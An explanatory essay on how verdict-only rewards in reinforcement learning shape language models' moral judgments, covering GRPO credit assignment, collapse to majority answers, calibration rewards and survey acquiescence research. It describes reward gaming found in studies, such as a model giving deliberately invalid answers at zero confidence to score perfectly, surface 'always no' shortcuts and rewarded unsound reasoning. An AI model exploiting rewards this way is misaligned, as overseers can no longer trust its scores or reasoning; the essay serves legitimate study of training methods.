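# What models learn when value training rewards only yes-or-no verdicts

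## What a yes-or-no reward is and what it might teach

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, having learned from a very large collection of writing which piece is likely to come next. Developers then train it further to behave as they want. Part of this training concerns values, such as how the model should answer when someone asks about euthanasia, immigration or a lie told out of kindness. A cheap way to train on such questions is to put them in yes-or-no form, write a reference answer to each, and reward the model when its answer matches. It is much less clear what the model learns besides the answers. It might learn to reason about hard cases, or it might learn that answering "no" is usually rewarded.

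A training set might include the question of whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient who asks if she will live to see her daughter's wedding, with "no" as the recorded answer. In one training step, the model writes several answers, say four, each ending in a yes-or-no verdict. The first reaches "no" because the patient has decisions to make and needs the truth to make them. The second reaches "no" from the false claim that nurses who lie always get caught. The third is a sentence of padding followed by "no". The fourth weighs honesty against mercy with some care, notes that the patient may want comfort more than a forecast, and concludes "yes". A short program checks only the last word of each answer and gives them rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.

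The training program then uses the scores to change the model. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm described in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it compares each score with the average of its group, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that every word in an answer gets its credit from a single number that depends only on the final verdict. So the false claim about nurses getting caught earns the same credit as the good argument, and the careful weighing in the fourth answer becomes less likely along with its "yes". Each step shifts the model only slightly, but the shifts add up over the many steps of a training run.

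This is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The example uses a verdict-only reward, which gives an answer 1 if its verdict matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever reasoning came before it. *Rewards as Labels* (2026) treats such scores only as labels that sort a batch of answers into two groups.

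Two other kinds of training give the model more information than a yes-or-no reward does. In supervised fine-tuning, someone writes an answer to the nurse question, including the reasons, and the model learns to reproduce it. In preference comparison, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and training moves the model toward answers like the one picked. Even when both answers say "no", one may be picked because it is better argued.

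### Contested questions and checkable ones

Researchers developed much of this kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where correct answers are undisputed and can be checked. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that the intermediate steps can often be checked too, since a compiler rejects faulty code and software can verify many lines of algebra. They work at Meta on detecting posts that break the company's rules, and they note that content moderation has no "safety compiler" to audit a model's reasoning.

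A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and no agreed check settles the answer. OpenAI makes the same distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it argues that intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics but does not by itself tell a model which trade-offs to make between values.

The reference answer to a contested question is therefore somebody's decision. It may come from a majority of raters, a policy team or a moral theory, and the choice of source can change which answers are rewarded. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had a language model reason through each one three times: as a utilitarian (produce the most good), as a deontologist (respect one's duties) and as a virtue ethicist (act as a good person would). The model's choices gave them three answer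 keys to the same questions. One dilemma concerns a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will. Killing him is the right answer under the utilitarian key, and refusing is the right answer under the other two. A model that refuses would therefore be rewarded in two of the training runs but not in the third.

Some moral reasoning may still be better than others. Zhang and colleagues trained models on moral dilemmas with a rubric, a weighted checklist written by people, and found that high-scoring answers resembled one another more closely than those to mathematics problems did. The checklist may explain some of that, since it was the same for every answer to a given dilemma. Still, the result fits a familiar situation in which people disagree about the verdict but mostly agree about what a decent discussion would have to mention.

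### Where verdict rewards are in use

Yes-or-no rewards are used mainly to train judge models, which are language models that grade the output of other models. Hong and colleagues call a reward for the correct verdict the dominant approach there. In *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, the judge reads a request and two responses, reasons about them, names the better one, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 came from everyday chat requests with no checkable answer. For those, the researchers had a model respond to a deliberately altered version of the request and counted that response as the worse of the two. This gave each pair a right answer without anyone having to judge which response was better.

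The larger judge, with 70 billion parameters, improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on a benchmark of responses with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on one of human preferences. The smaller judge improved by about four points on both, so the contrast between benchmarks is suggestive at best. Hong and colleagues offer a reason to expect it. A judge must choose criteria and then apply them rigorously. The criterion is obvious for a mathematics problem, but in the nurse's case, most of the question is whether honesty or the patient's comfort should count for more, and a verdict reward influences that choice only indirectly. Judges that Hong and colleagues trained on people's written reasons for their preferences beat verdict-trained ones by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories and stayed competitive on objective ones.

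Yes-or-no rewards are attractive in content moderation because training can need far fewer labeled examples. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands, in a field where a few thousand expert labels can take months to collect. But rewarding the model for matching the label soon stopped improving it, and they added rewards for format, for length, and for reasoning that met a rubric. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On one task, the added rewards raised a small model's F1 score from 0.49 to 0.61, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The labels come from trained reviewers and a written policy, so they leave less room for disagreement than the question about the nurse.

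An and Du come closer to that question. One of their dilemmas is whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Their model, like the imaginary one above, wrote four answers per dilemma. A choice that matched the answer key earned 3 points and the opposite choice lost 1. An answer with no clear choice lost 3, so hedging lost more points than choosing wrongly. The model could also earn up to 2 points for using vocabulary typical of the target theory, so the reward did not depend only on the verdict.

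The companies behind the most capable models say they train with more than yes-or-no verdicts. OpenAI says it trains toward its Model Spec, a long public statement of intended behaviour with decision rubrics for grey areas and examples of good and bad responses. It also mentions deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason over written policies before it answers. Anthropic uses a written constitution at several stages of training, and its model Claude draws on that text to generate practice conversations, responses and rankings of responses. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, favour explaining rules to a model over merely imposing them because they think that training a narrow behaviour also affects the model more broadly. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might come to treat protecting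 itself from blame as part of its character. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe training that combines documents, example conversations and varied reinforcement learning, and report that examples which explain a choice worked better than correct choices alone.

None of these accounts describes the full training process, and either company may well use a verdict reward as part of it. But the accounts give no evidence that a frontier model learned its values from verdicts alone.

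### Three things a model might learn

The hopeful possibility is that the model learns to reason. The most reliable way to get the nurse question and a thousand others right might be to work out who could be harmed, who has consented and what people owe one another. If the model learned to do this, the skill would carry over to cases it has never seen.

The model might also learn how confident to be. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that agree with the reference. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that matched, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 match, the gap is 20 points. If it gives another 100 at 60% confidence and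 60 match, the gap for that group is zero, and the error over all 200 is 10 points.

Or the model might learn a surface pattern, such as saying "no", picking the first option, avoiding "it depends", or keeping the explanation short. Any of these can raise the score if the training questions happen to favor it. A model can also learn several things at once. It may reason well about nurses and still have a bias toward "no" that decides close cases.

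High agreement with the reference answers is compatible with all of this, so telling the possibilities apart takes other observations.

**Reversed pairs** can reveal a model's habit of giving the same answer whatever the question. One such pair is "May the nurse lie?" and "Must the nurse refrain from lying?", asked separately. Someone who objects to the lie answers "no" and then "yes", while a model with a habit of saying "no" gives that answer both times. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, warns that one reversal cannot show what went wrong, because a yes-or-no answer combines a judgment, a word and a position in the list of options. Huang varies these separately and also has models rate each course of action on a graded scale, which measures their view without using "yes" or "no". Showing that the verdict reward caused a bias would also require running the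 pairs before and after training, since the model may already have had the habit. Whitehouse and colleagues built a reversal into the reward. In one version, their judge was rewarded only if it chose correctly with the two responses in both orders, so choosing a response because it came first was no longer rewarded.

**Unfamiliar cases** test whether reasoning carries over, provided that they break the pattern of the training set. An and Du held back 50 dilemmas, scored how well the model's choices fitted each of the three theories, and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score on these dilemmas from 0.207 to 0.964. Training on duties raised the duty-based score from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through, before it fell, and training on virtue brought no improvement. These are the best scores from any point in each run, so they overstate how well the training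 worked. In the evaluation part of the full dataset, the duty-based key favoured the first of the two actions 74.7% of the time, so a model that always chose the first would have appeared fairly good at duty-based reasoning. The 50 test dilemmas came from a filtered subset where the split may differ, but the example shows why new cases are not enough if they lean the same way as the training set. OpenAI describes the general risk that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations.

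**Stated confidence** should be compared with how far people actually agree. Suppose 60 in 100 informed people would say "no" to the nurse, and the answer key records only "no". A model that is 100% sure of "no" has no calibration error against the key, but it greatly overstates how far people agree. A surface habit can also produce good calibration. If "no" is the reference answer to 70% of the questions, a model that always answers "no, 70% sure" has an expected calibration error of zero, even though it has learned nothing about any particular case.

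A model's apparent confidence also depends on where in its output it is measured. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities their models gave to the final label clustered near 0 and 1. They attribute this to the written reasoning, which usually contains the conclusion before the model gives the label, so the extreme values are not clear evidence that the reward caused overconfidence. When they sampled several lines of reasoning and averaged the probabilities, some of the values moved back toward the middle.

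Checking **the soundness of the reasons** is the most direct test of reasoning, and the most laborious, because someone has to read them. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and were often empty by the end. Supervised fine-tuning before this training preserved the form of the reasoning, but the models then wrote plausible arguments to fit the label, some with no basis in the policy they were applying. *Judging the Justification* (2026) argues more generally that supervising judge models by verdict alone does not separate a well-argued judgment from a badly argued one that reaches the same verdict.

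One remedy is to grade the argument as well. *R-Align* (2026) proposes a reward of 1 only when the verdict is correct and a second model approves the reasoning. The answer about nurses who always get caught would then lose its point, but the careful answer that ended in "yes" would still get 0. This is right for a mathematics problem, since a wrong result means there is a mistake somewhere. On a contested question, a verdict that differs from the key may mean only that the writer of the key took the other side, so a fair test of soundness has to grade the argument without using the key.

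## What the reward can and cannot tell a model

Suppose 100 raters are asked whether a doctor may help a terminally ill adult to die, and 70 say yes. A developer then trains a model on this question with a verdict-only reward. Each time the model answers, the training program picks one rater at random and uses that rater's answer as the reference. Over many steps, about 70% of the reference answers will be yes and 30% no, so the data preserves the raters' disagreement. Whether the model learns any of this disagreement depends on what the training maximizes.

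### Why the majority answer takes everything

Let p be the probability that the model says yes. A yes matches the rater's answer 70% of the time and a no matches it 30% of the time, so the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. A model that always says yes earns 0.70 on average, while one that copies the raters' split by saying yes 70% of the time earns 0.58. "It depends" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, because no rater's recorded answer matches it.

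The size of the majority hardly matters. If 51 raters had said yes, the expected reward would be 0.49 + 0.02p, which is still highest when the model always says yes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward puts all of a model's probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and the model tries every possible output.

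Training continues to change the model even when it matches the raters' split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) explains why with a simplified learner that chooses among a few fixed outcomes. The push on each outcome is its current probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. Suppose yes earns 0.7, no earns 0.3, and the model says yes 70% of the time. The average reward is then 0.58, so the push is 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.58) = +0.084 for yes and 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.58) = −0.084 for no, and the model moves further toward yes. The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. At 70% yes, both answers then earn 1, so the model stays at the raters' split.

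A developer could also reward abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes schemes that give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between, typically 0.5, for "I don't know". On a yes-or-no question, 0.5 is too little to change anything, because the more popular verdict always matches at least half the raters. With a higher reward, the developer would be choosing how much disagreement makes a question count as contested. At 0.75, "it depends" would be the best answer when raters split 70–30 or 74–26, but not when they split 76–24.

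### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training recipes subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes the expected reward minus this penalty. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

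If the model starts out equally likely to answer yes or no and β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight on yes by e⁷ and the weight on no by e³. The odds of yes become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a 98% probability. The penalty keeps the probability of no at 2%, compared with the 30% that disagreed.

A heavier penalty keeps the model closer to where it began. From an even start, a weight of about 0.47 would put the optimum at 70% yes, matching the raters. But a question that split the raters 90–10 would need 0.36, and the result also depends on the starting point. With β = 0.1, a model that starts at 10% yes on the 70–30 question ends at 86%. No single weight therefore reproduces the raters' opinions across a whole set of questions. The weights used in practice can also be small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used 0.04. In this formula, that weight takes the 70–30 question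 from an even start to more than 99.99% yes, though the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. Damani and colleagues used no penalty.

### The same data under supervised fine-tuning

Suppose a supervised learner is trained on the same 100 answers, 70 "yes" and 30 "no". Training lowers its loss, which is the average of −log(the probability it gave to the rater's answer). If it gives "yes" a probability of p, the loss for this question is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, using natural logarithms. At p = 0.98 it would be 1.19, because the model would give only a 2% chance to the answer 30 raters chose, and at p = 1 it would be infinite.

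So yes-or-no data can teach a model how divided people are. The division disappears when training maximizes the reward for matching.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference by the direction in which each method measures divergence. Supervised training penalizes a model for missing any part of the target distribution, while reinforcement learning lets it settle on one peak and ignore the rest. This direction matters when a model is too limited to fit its target. In the two-answer case, the model can fit any target exactly, so the difference comes from the targets, which are 70–30 for supervised training and 98–2 for the penalized reward.

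The supervised result applies at the optimum, but a real training set may have only one rater per question. The model can then learn the 70% only by treating similar questions alike, and if it trains on the same data many times, it may memorize individual answers instead.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to match how people's answers are divided if someone changes the reward. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models to imitate survey respondents and note that rewarding exact matches pushes a model toward the most frequent response. They add a reward equal to the share of people who gave an answer minus the share of the model's own recent outputs that gave it. If 70% of people said yes but 90% of the model's recent outputs did, another yes would get −0.2 and a no would get +0.2. If the model also said yes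 70% of the time, both would get 0. They compute the shares separately for groups such as Republicans or people over 65, so that a model cannot score well by giving everybody the national average. In their tests, this brought the model's answers closer to the survey results at about the same accuracy.

### What a majority label removes

Every method so far used the raters' individual answers. Many datasets keep only a majority label, which takes the most common answer as the single reference answer. The doctor question is then labeled "yes", and the 30 "no" answers are dropped before training starts. A question that split people 51–49 gets the same label as one that split them 99–1.

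If a dataset stores only "yes" for a question that people disagreed on, no training objective can recover the shares who answered yes and no. The supervised optimum becomes 100% yes, since every example of the question is labeled yes. Dividing the reward by frequency, as Sinha and colleagues do, also leads to 100%, because answering no earns no reward. Ma and colleagues' reward would steer the model toward a target of 100%. To keep the disagreement, the dataset has to store either the individual answers or a soft label, which records the shares.

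A majority label can discard a large share of annotators' judgments even on fairly ordinary tasks. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which people compared the outputs of language models. Pairs of annotators agreed 68% of the time in one and 72% in the other. If every comparison split its annotators 80–20, pairs would agree 68% of the time, and a majority label would discard one judgment in five. The loss is greater on the doctor question, where two randomly chosen raters would agree only 58% of the time.

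### Rewarding an honest confidence

Another way to keep the uncertainty is to have the model state its confidence. Damani and colleagues ask for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is still 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, but they subtract the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0.

Suppose a model says yes with confidence q, and 70 of 100 raters also say yes. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² when a rater's verdict matches the model's and −q² when it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore 0.7[1 − (1 − q)²] − 0.3q², which simplifies to 1.4q − q². It peaks at 0.49, when q = 0.7. Saying yes with full confidence gives an expected reward of 0.40, and saying no with confidence 0.3, the share of raters who say no, gives 0.09.

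The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is best when the model states the true probability. Under the combined reward, an honest answer with a match probability of p earns p² on average, so the more likely verdict always earns a higher reward. The model still says yes every time, but the reward preserves the 0.7 probability attached to that answer.

The reward needs both the Brier score and the point for matching the verdict. With the Brier score alone, an honest "yes, 0.7" would score −0.21 on average, while a nonsense answer with confidence 0 would score a perfect 0, because it is certain to be wrong and 0 is therefore the correct confidence. The point for matching normally makes the honest answer score higher. But this works only if the scoring rule is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how much a poor forecast can lower the reward.

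The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has no such limit. Under it, an honest yes on the doctor question would earn 0.7 − 0.61 = 0.09, slightly more than nonsense. If the raters had split 60–40, it would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, and the model would do better to answer "it depends" with confidence 0. On yes-or-no questions, raising the bonus for a match to about 1.4 would fix this, because the more likely verdict always has at least a 50% chance of matching. Open-ended questions have no such minimum, and Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus is enough in general. They also produced the failure in a toy task where a model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave a deliberately invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.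 With the Brier score it got 34% right. The failure did not appear when they trained on a standard question-answering dataset, so the risk depends on how uncertain the questions are.

On a contested question, a stated confidence of 0.7 is a forecast about raters, because the reward compares the model's answer with a rater's. The confidence that earns the most reward doesn't depend on moral uncertainty, in the sense of how strong the reasons are on each side. A model could represent assisted dying as clearly permissible and still earn the most by stating 0.7 if 70% of raters say yes, or represent the arguments as balanced and earn the most by stating 0.95 if 95% do. If the reference answer is a majority label, the best confidence is the chance that the majority said yes, which is close to 1 for a familiar question. If a company's policy team wrote the answer key, the model learns to forecast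 the policy team's answers.

### How GRPO spreads the credit

The calculations above concern how an ideal learner would end up behaving. GRPO reaches that behavior by comparing each answer's reward with its group's average. It divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The result, called the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

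If six of eight answers match the key, the average reward is 0.75. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that for rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of the share right times the share wrong, here √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.75)/0.43 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.43 = −1.73. With seven right, the figures would be +0.38 and −2.65, so training pushes down each verdict that disagrees with the key harder as such verdicts become rarer.

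*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. A made-up claim in one of the six right answers therefore gets +0.58, while careful reasoning in one of the two wrong ones gets −1.73. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that giving every token the same score can make training noisier even in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an alternative in which a separate model scores each reasoning step, but somebody then has to decide what makes a step in a moral argument good.

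Two answers that both end in yes earn the same reward, so the formula for the penalized optimum multiplies their starting probabilities by the same factor. If the starting model's yes answers to this question included two unsound arguments for every sound one, the optimum would keep that ratio. Any improvement in the reasoning has to come from training on other questions, where the unsound argument leads to the wrong verdict.

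When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026), which trained a model on physics problems, filtered out questions that the model always or never solved, about 22% of the total. Once the model says yes in all eight answers to the doctor question, they are either all right or all wrong, depending on the rater. The 30 dissenting raters are still in the data, but they no longer affect the model.

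GRPO's group comparison can also spoil a reward that someone designed to preserve uncertainty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced one such problem to the division by the standard deviation. Imagine two answers to the doctor question, "yes, 0.7" and "yes, 0.9", scored by the Brier-score reward:

| Rater | Effect of stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 | After dividing by the standard deviation |
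|---|---|---|
| Says yes (70%) | gains 0.08 | 0.9 gets +1, 0.7 gets −1 |
| Says no (30%) | loses 0.32 | 0.9 gets −1, 0.7 gets +1 |
| Average | loses 0.04 | 0.9 gets +0.4, 0.7 gets −0.4 |

The division makes a large loss count the same as a small gain, so training favors the overconfident answer, which gains more often than it loses. Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO made models badly overconfident about outcomes that vary by chance, and that removing the division fixed this. Damani and colleagues had removed it from their own training.

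Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found a second problem, which remains even without the division. They studied a reward meant to reproduce a target split, here 70% yes and 30% no. It gives each answer twice its target share (1.4 for yes and 0.6 for no) and subtracts a point if the other answer in a group of two gives the same verdict. If both answers are yes, both lose the point, so they tie and the model learns nothing. If they differ, neither loses it, and yes beats no by 1.4 to 0.6. The penalty therefore never affects a comparison, and the model goes to 100% yes. By their formula, groups of eight would end at 97% yes, and even extremely large groups at 90%. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward brings the optimum back to 70%. When they trained a model on real opinion surveys with groups of two, it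 did collapse onto the majority answers.

### Lucky guesses

A yes-or-no format also makes it easy for a model to reach the right answer without sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning always leads to the reference answer on a set of questions, and a model reasons soundly on 40% of them. On the other 60%, it picks a side at random and writes a plausible argument for it, so it is right on half of those. Its overall accuracy is 40% + 30% = 70%, and 30 of every 70 rewarded answers, or 43%, are unsound.

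If a question had 100 equally likely wrong answers instead of one, a guess would succeed about 1% of the time, and fewer than 2% of the rewarded answers would be unsound. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to explain why verdict rewards suit mathematics better than judge models, which choose between two responses. They found right verdicts with flawed reasons far more often in judging than in mathematics. They also point out that developers of mathematical models often remove true-or-false questions from the training data or rewrite them so that the model must produce the answer itself. Developers cannot easily rewrite a value question such as "May a doctor help?" to have many possible answers.

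Over enough questions, training still favors sound reasoning, although it also reinforces many lucky guesses along the way. In a typical group of ten answers from this model, four are sound, three are lucky and three are wrong. GRPO gives +0.65 to each of the seven right answers and −1.53 to each of the three wrong ones. Sound reasoning therefore averages +0.65, while guessing, which produces both the lucky and the wrong answers, averages −0.44.

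### Shortcuts and reversed pairs

When the reference answers are unbalanced, a model can do better than random guessing without reasoning. If 800 of 1,000 reference answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" gets an average reward of 0.8 without using the questions. A model that reasoned soundly but matched the reference answers 75% of the time would get less. It is easy to produce an unbalanced set by accident, for instance by collecting temptations and asking whether it would be all right to give in to them.

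The usual remedy is to include both questions in each reversed pair, such as "May a doctor help a terminally ill adult to die?" and "Must a doctor refuse to help a terminally ill adult to die?" Exactly half the reference answers are then "no", so a model that always answers "no" earns an average reward of 0.5.

A stricter version gives the reward only when the model answers both questions in a pair correctly. A model that always says no then gets no reward, and one that guesses at random on each question is rewarded a quarter of the time instead of half. For the model that reasons soundly 40% of the time, the share of rewarded answers that are unsound falls from 43% to 27%. Whitehouse and colleagues applied the same principle to their judge, which had to choose correctly between two responses when shown them in both orders.

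Reversing questions keeps a model from scoring well by always answering "no", but the model can still score well by always treating the act as forbidden. If the 800 "no" answers all forbid something, a model can answer "no" to every "may" question and "yes" to every "must refuse" question and still earn 0.8. To remove this shortcut, the developer has to include as many permissible acts as forbidden ones. On contested questions, that means deciding in advance what is permissible.

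### The case for rewarding only verdicts

Developers use a yes-or-no reward despite its limits partly because it is cheaper than grading arguments. It needs only one stored word per question and a program that compares it with the model's verdict. Grading arguments requires a person or another model to judge every answer, and a training run may produce millions of them.

A verdict check is also hard to game through style. A confident tone, tidy headings or a sympathetic opening may earn a higher score from a person or a judge model, but they cannot turn a mismatch into a match. Yang's physics experiments give this some support. One version of the training rewarded only the final answer, while another added partial credit for features such as formatting, consistent units and respect for conservation laws. The answer-only version did better on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9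 percentage points, and tied on the fourth. Yang's explanation is that the partial credit mostly changed the ranking among wrong answers, so it rewarded them for looking like good physics. A reward for mentioning autonomy and consent could easily have the same effect in ethics, though a physics problem has a correct answer to check against when the form misleads.

A verdict reward also leaves the model free to find ways of reasoning that its developers would not have thought to write down, and the model does not inherit a rubric's blind spots. This can work well where answers can be checked. Damani and colleagues' ordinary verdict-trained model improved from 56.1% to 72.9% on mathematics problems without anyone grading its steps.

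That freedom is useful only when good reasoning receives more reward than the alternatives. In the guessing example, sound reasoning received an average reward of 1 because it always reached the reference answer, while guessing received 0.5. But on the doctor question, the raters split 70–30 in favor of yes. If people who reason soundly split the same way, a model that reasoned as well as they do and reached their conclusions in the same proportions would match a random rater 58% of the time. A model that always said yes without reasoning would match 70% of the time, so training would move the first model toward the second.

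## Survey experiments on agreement and wording

The calculations about the doctor question were based on the assumption that 70 of the 100 raters favor letting a doctor help. If the question had been worded differently, 60 or 80 of the same raters might have said yes. Survey researchers have measured such differences since the 1940s.

Survey researchers study the effects of question form mainly through split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different form of the same question, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the halves should hold much the same opinions, so a gap too large for chance must come from the form. Such an experiment seldom shows which form is better, as Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*. Researchers have nothing to check an opinion against, whereas they can check a stated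 wage against a payslip.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which half the sample said whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half said whether it should forbid them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 75% said no to allowing the speeches, but only 54% said yes to forbidding them. According to Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

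People in both halves leaned toward "no." 75% said no to allowing the speeches, and 46% said no to forbidding them. If everyone had simply been for or against the speeches, the two shares would have added up to 100%, but they added up to 121%.

Some people who answered no may have meant it. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* presents four experiments with 1,008 German adults and attributes the gap to indifferent people, who want a thing neither forbidden nor allowed. If 25% of Rugg's sample wanted the speeches allowed, 54% wanted them forbidden and 21% wanted neither, both results follow without anyone being inconsistent. That arithmetic proves little by itself, because a middle group of the right size would explain any lean toward no. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* instead proposes that people hold similar attitudes under either wording but translate them differently into yes and no.

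The same ambiguity affects a reversed pair such as "May a doctor help?" and "Must a doctor refuse?" A rater who answers "no" to both may have a yes-no bias, in this case a habit of saying no, or may instead think a doctor should be neither permitted to help nor required to refuse.

Several researchers, including Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, later repeated the forbid-allow experiment. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) recount in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* that the size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, varied across questions and studies. A meta-analysis of these studies still found a large average tendency to answer no.

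Wording effects occur with more than one verb, and even among people with a reason to answer carefully. Before the 2014 city elections in Utrecht, Holleman and colleagues varied the wording of 16 of the 30 statements on a Dutch website that compares voters' opinions with the parties' positions. Some users saw a statement that the most polluting cars should be allowed in the city center, while others saw one that they should be banned from it. The 31,112 people in the experiment had come for personal voting advice, but their answers still depended on the wording, whether the negative version used a word like "ban" or just added "not." The effects were stronger among users with less education and less interest in politics.

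An average effect doesn't reliably predict the effect for any single question. Kamoen and colleagues ran twelve experiments, each with about 200 readers, who judged a text on 13 pairs of opposites such as personal and impersonal. Only five pairs showed a general lean toward disagreeing with the negative word. For "impersonal", the lean averaged 0.59 points on a scale of about seven points, but it varied so much between experiments that a new one might well find no lean.

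### The tendency to agree

In many other experiments people lean toward yes. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Kalton and Schuman describe a test of it by Schuman and Presser. One group of Americans heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and another group heard the reverse. 59.6% agreed with the first statement, so about 59.6% should have disagreed with the second, but only 43.2% did. If these figures leave out people with no opinion, as survey analysts usually do, then 56.8% agreed with the second statement, and a majority agreed with each of two opposite statements.

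In *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) reviewed dozens of such comparisons and put the average effect at about 10 percentage points. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Across eight, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when the question offered both sides. Even without seeing a question, people asked to guess which answer an experimenter is imagining guess "agree" much more often than "disagree."

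These figures measure different things. Comparing agreement with a statement to disagreement with its reversal counts acquiescence twice, because acquiescence raises the first and lowers the second. The gap between 52% and 42% therefore amounts to about five extra points of agreement on each form, while the comparison with a two-sided question gives 14 points on a single form. So ten points is a reasonable round estimate for one question, though perhaps a high one. Krosnick finds comparable acquiescence on yes-or-no questions, with some signs that it may be weaker there than on agree-disagree questions.

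### Why people agree

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, arguing that some people are agreeable in general and answer questionnaires the same way. Sociologists have pointed to deference. A respondent who sees the interviewer or researcher as a social superior may agree with whatever the question seems to imply.

Krosnick prefers his own explanation, satisficing, which means settling for a good enough answer. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgment and picks the answer that fits it. Someone tired or uninterested does each step less thoroughly, or skips the search and the judgment and picks whatever looks reasonable, such as agreeing, which is polite and takes no thought.

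Low effort can also bias raters toward yes even when they sincerely look for reasons. People usually start by looking for reasons to agree, so those who tire before looking for reasons to disagree will say yes. Asked whether a doctor may help, such a rater might think only of a patient in pain and say yes. Asked instead whether a doctor must refuse, the same rater might think first of a patient under pressure from relatives and again say yes.

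The evidence in Krosnick's review fits low effort better than rival explanations of acquiescence. People acquiesce more when a question is hard, when they are tired or have been encouraged to guess, and when the interview is by telephone rather than face to face. Studies are evenly split on whether acquiescence is linked to low social status, and its links with personality are weak. But low effort should also produce more agreement among people who care little about a topic or have little confidence in their opinion, and the studies that looked for this did not find it.

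If raters giving moral verdicts say yes because they are tired, shorter sessions and easier wording should help, but these changes would do little about raters who think the company paying them wants a yes.

### How general the tendency is

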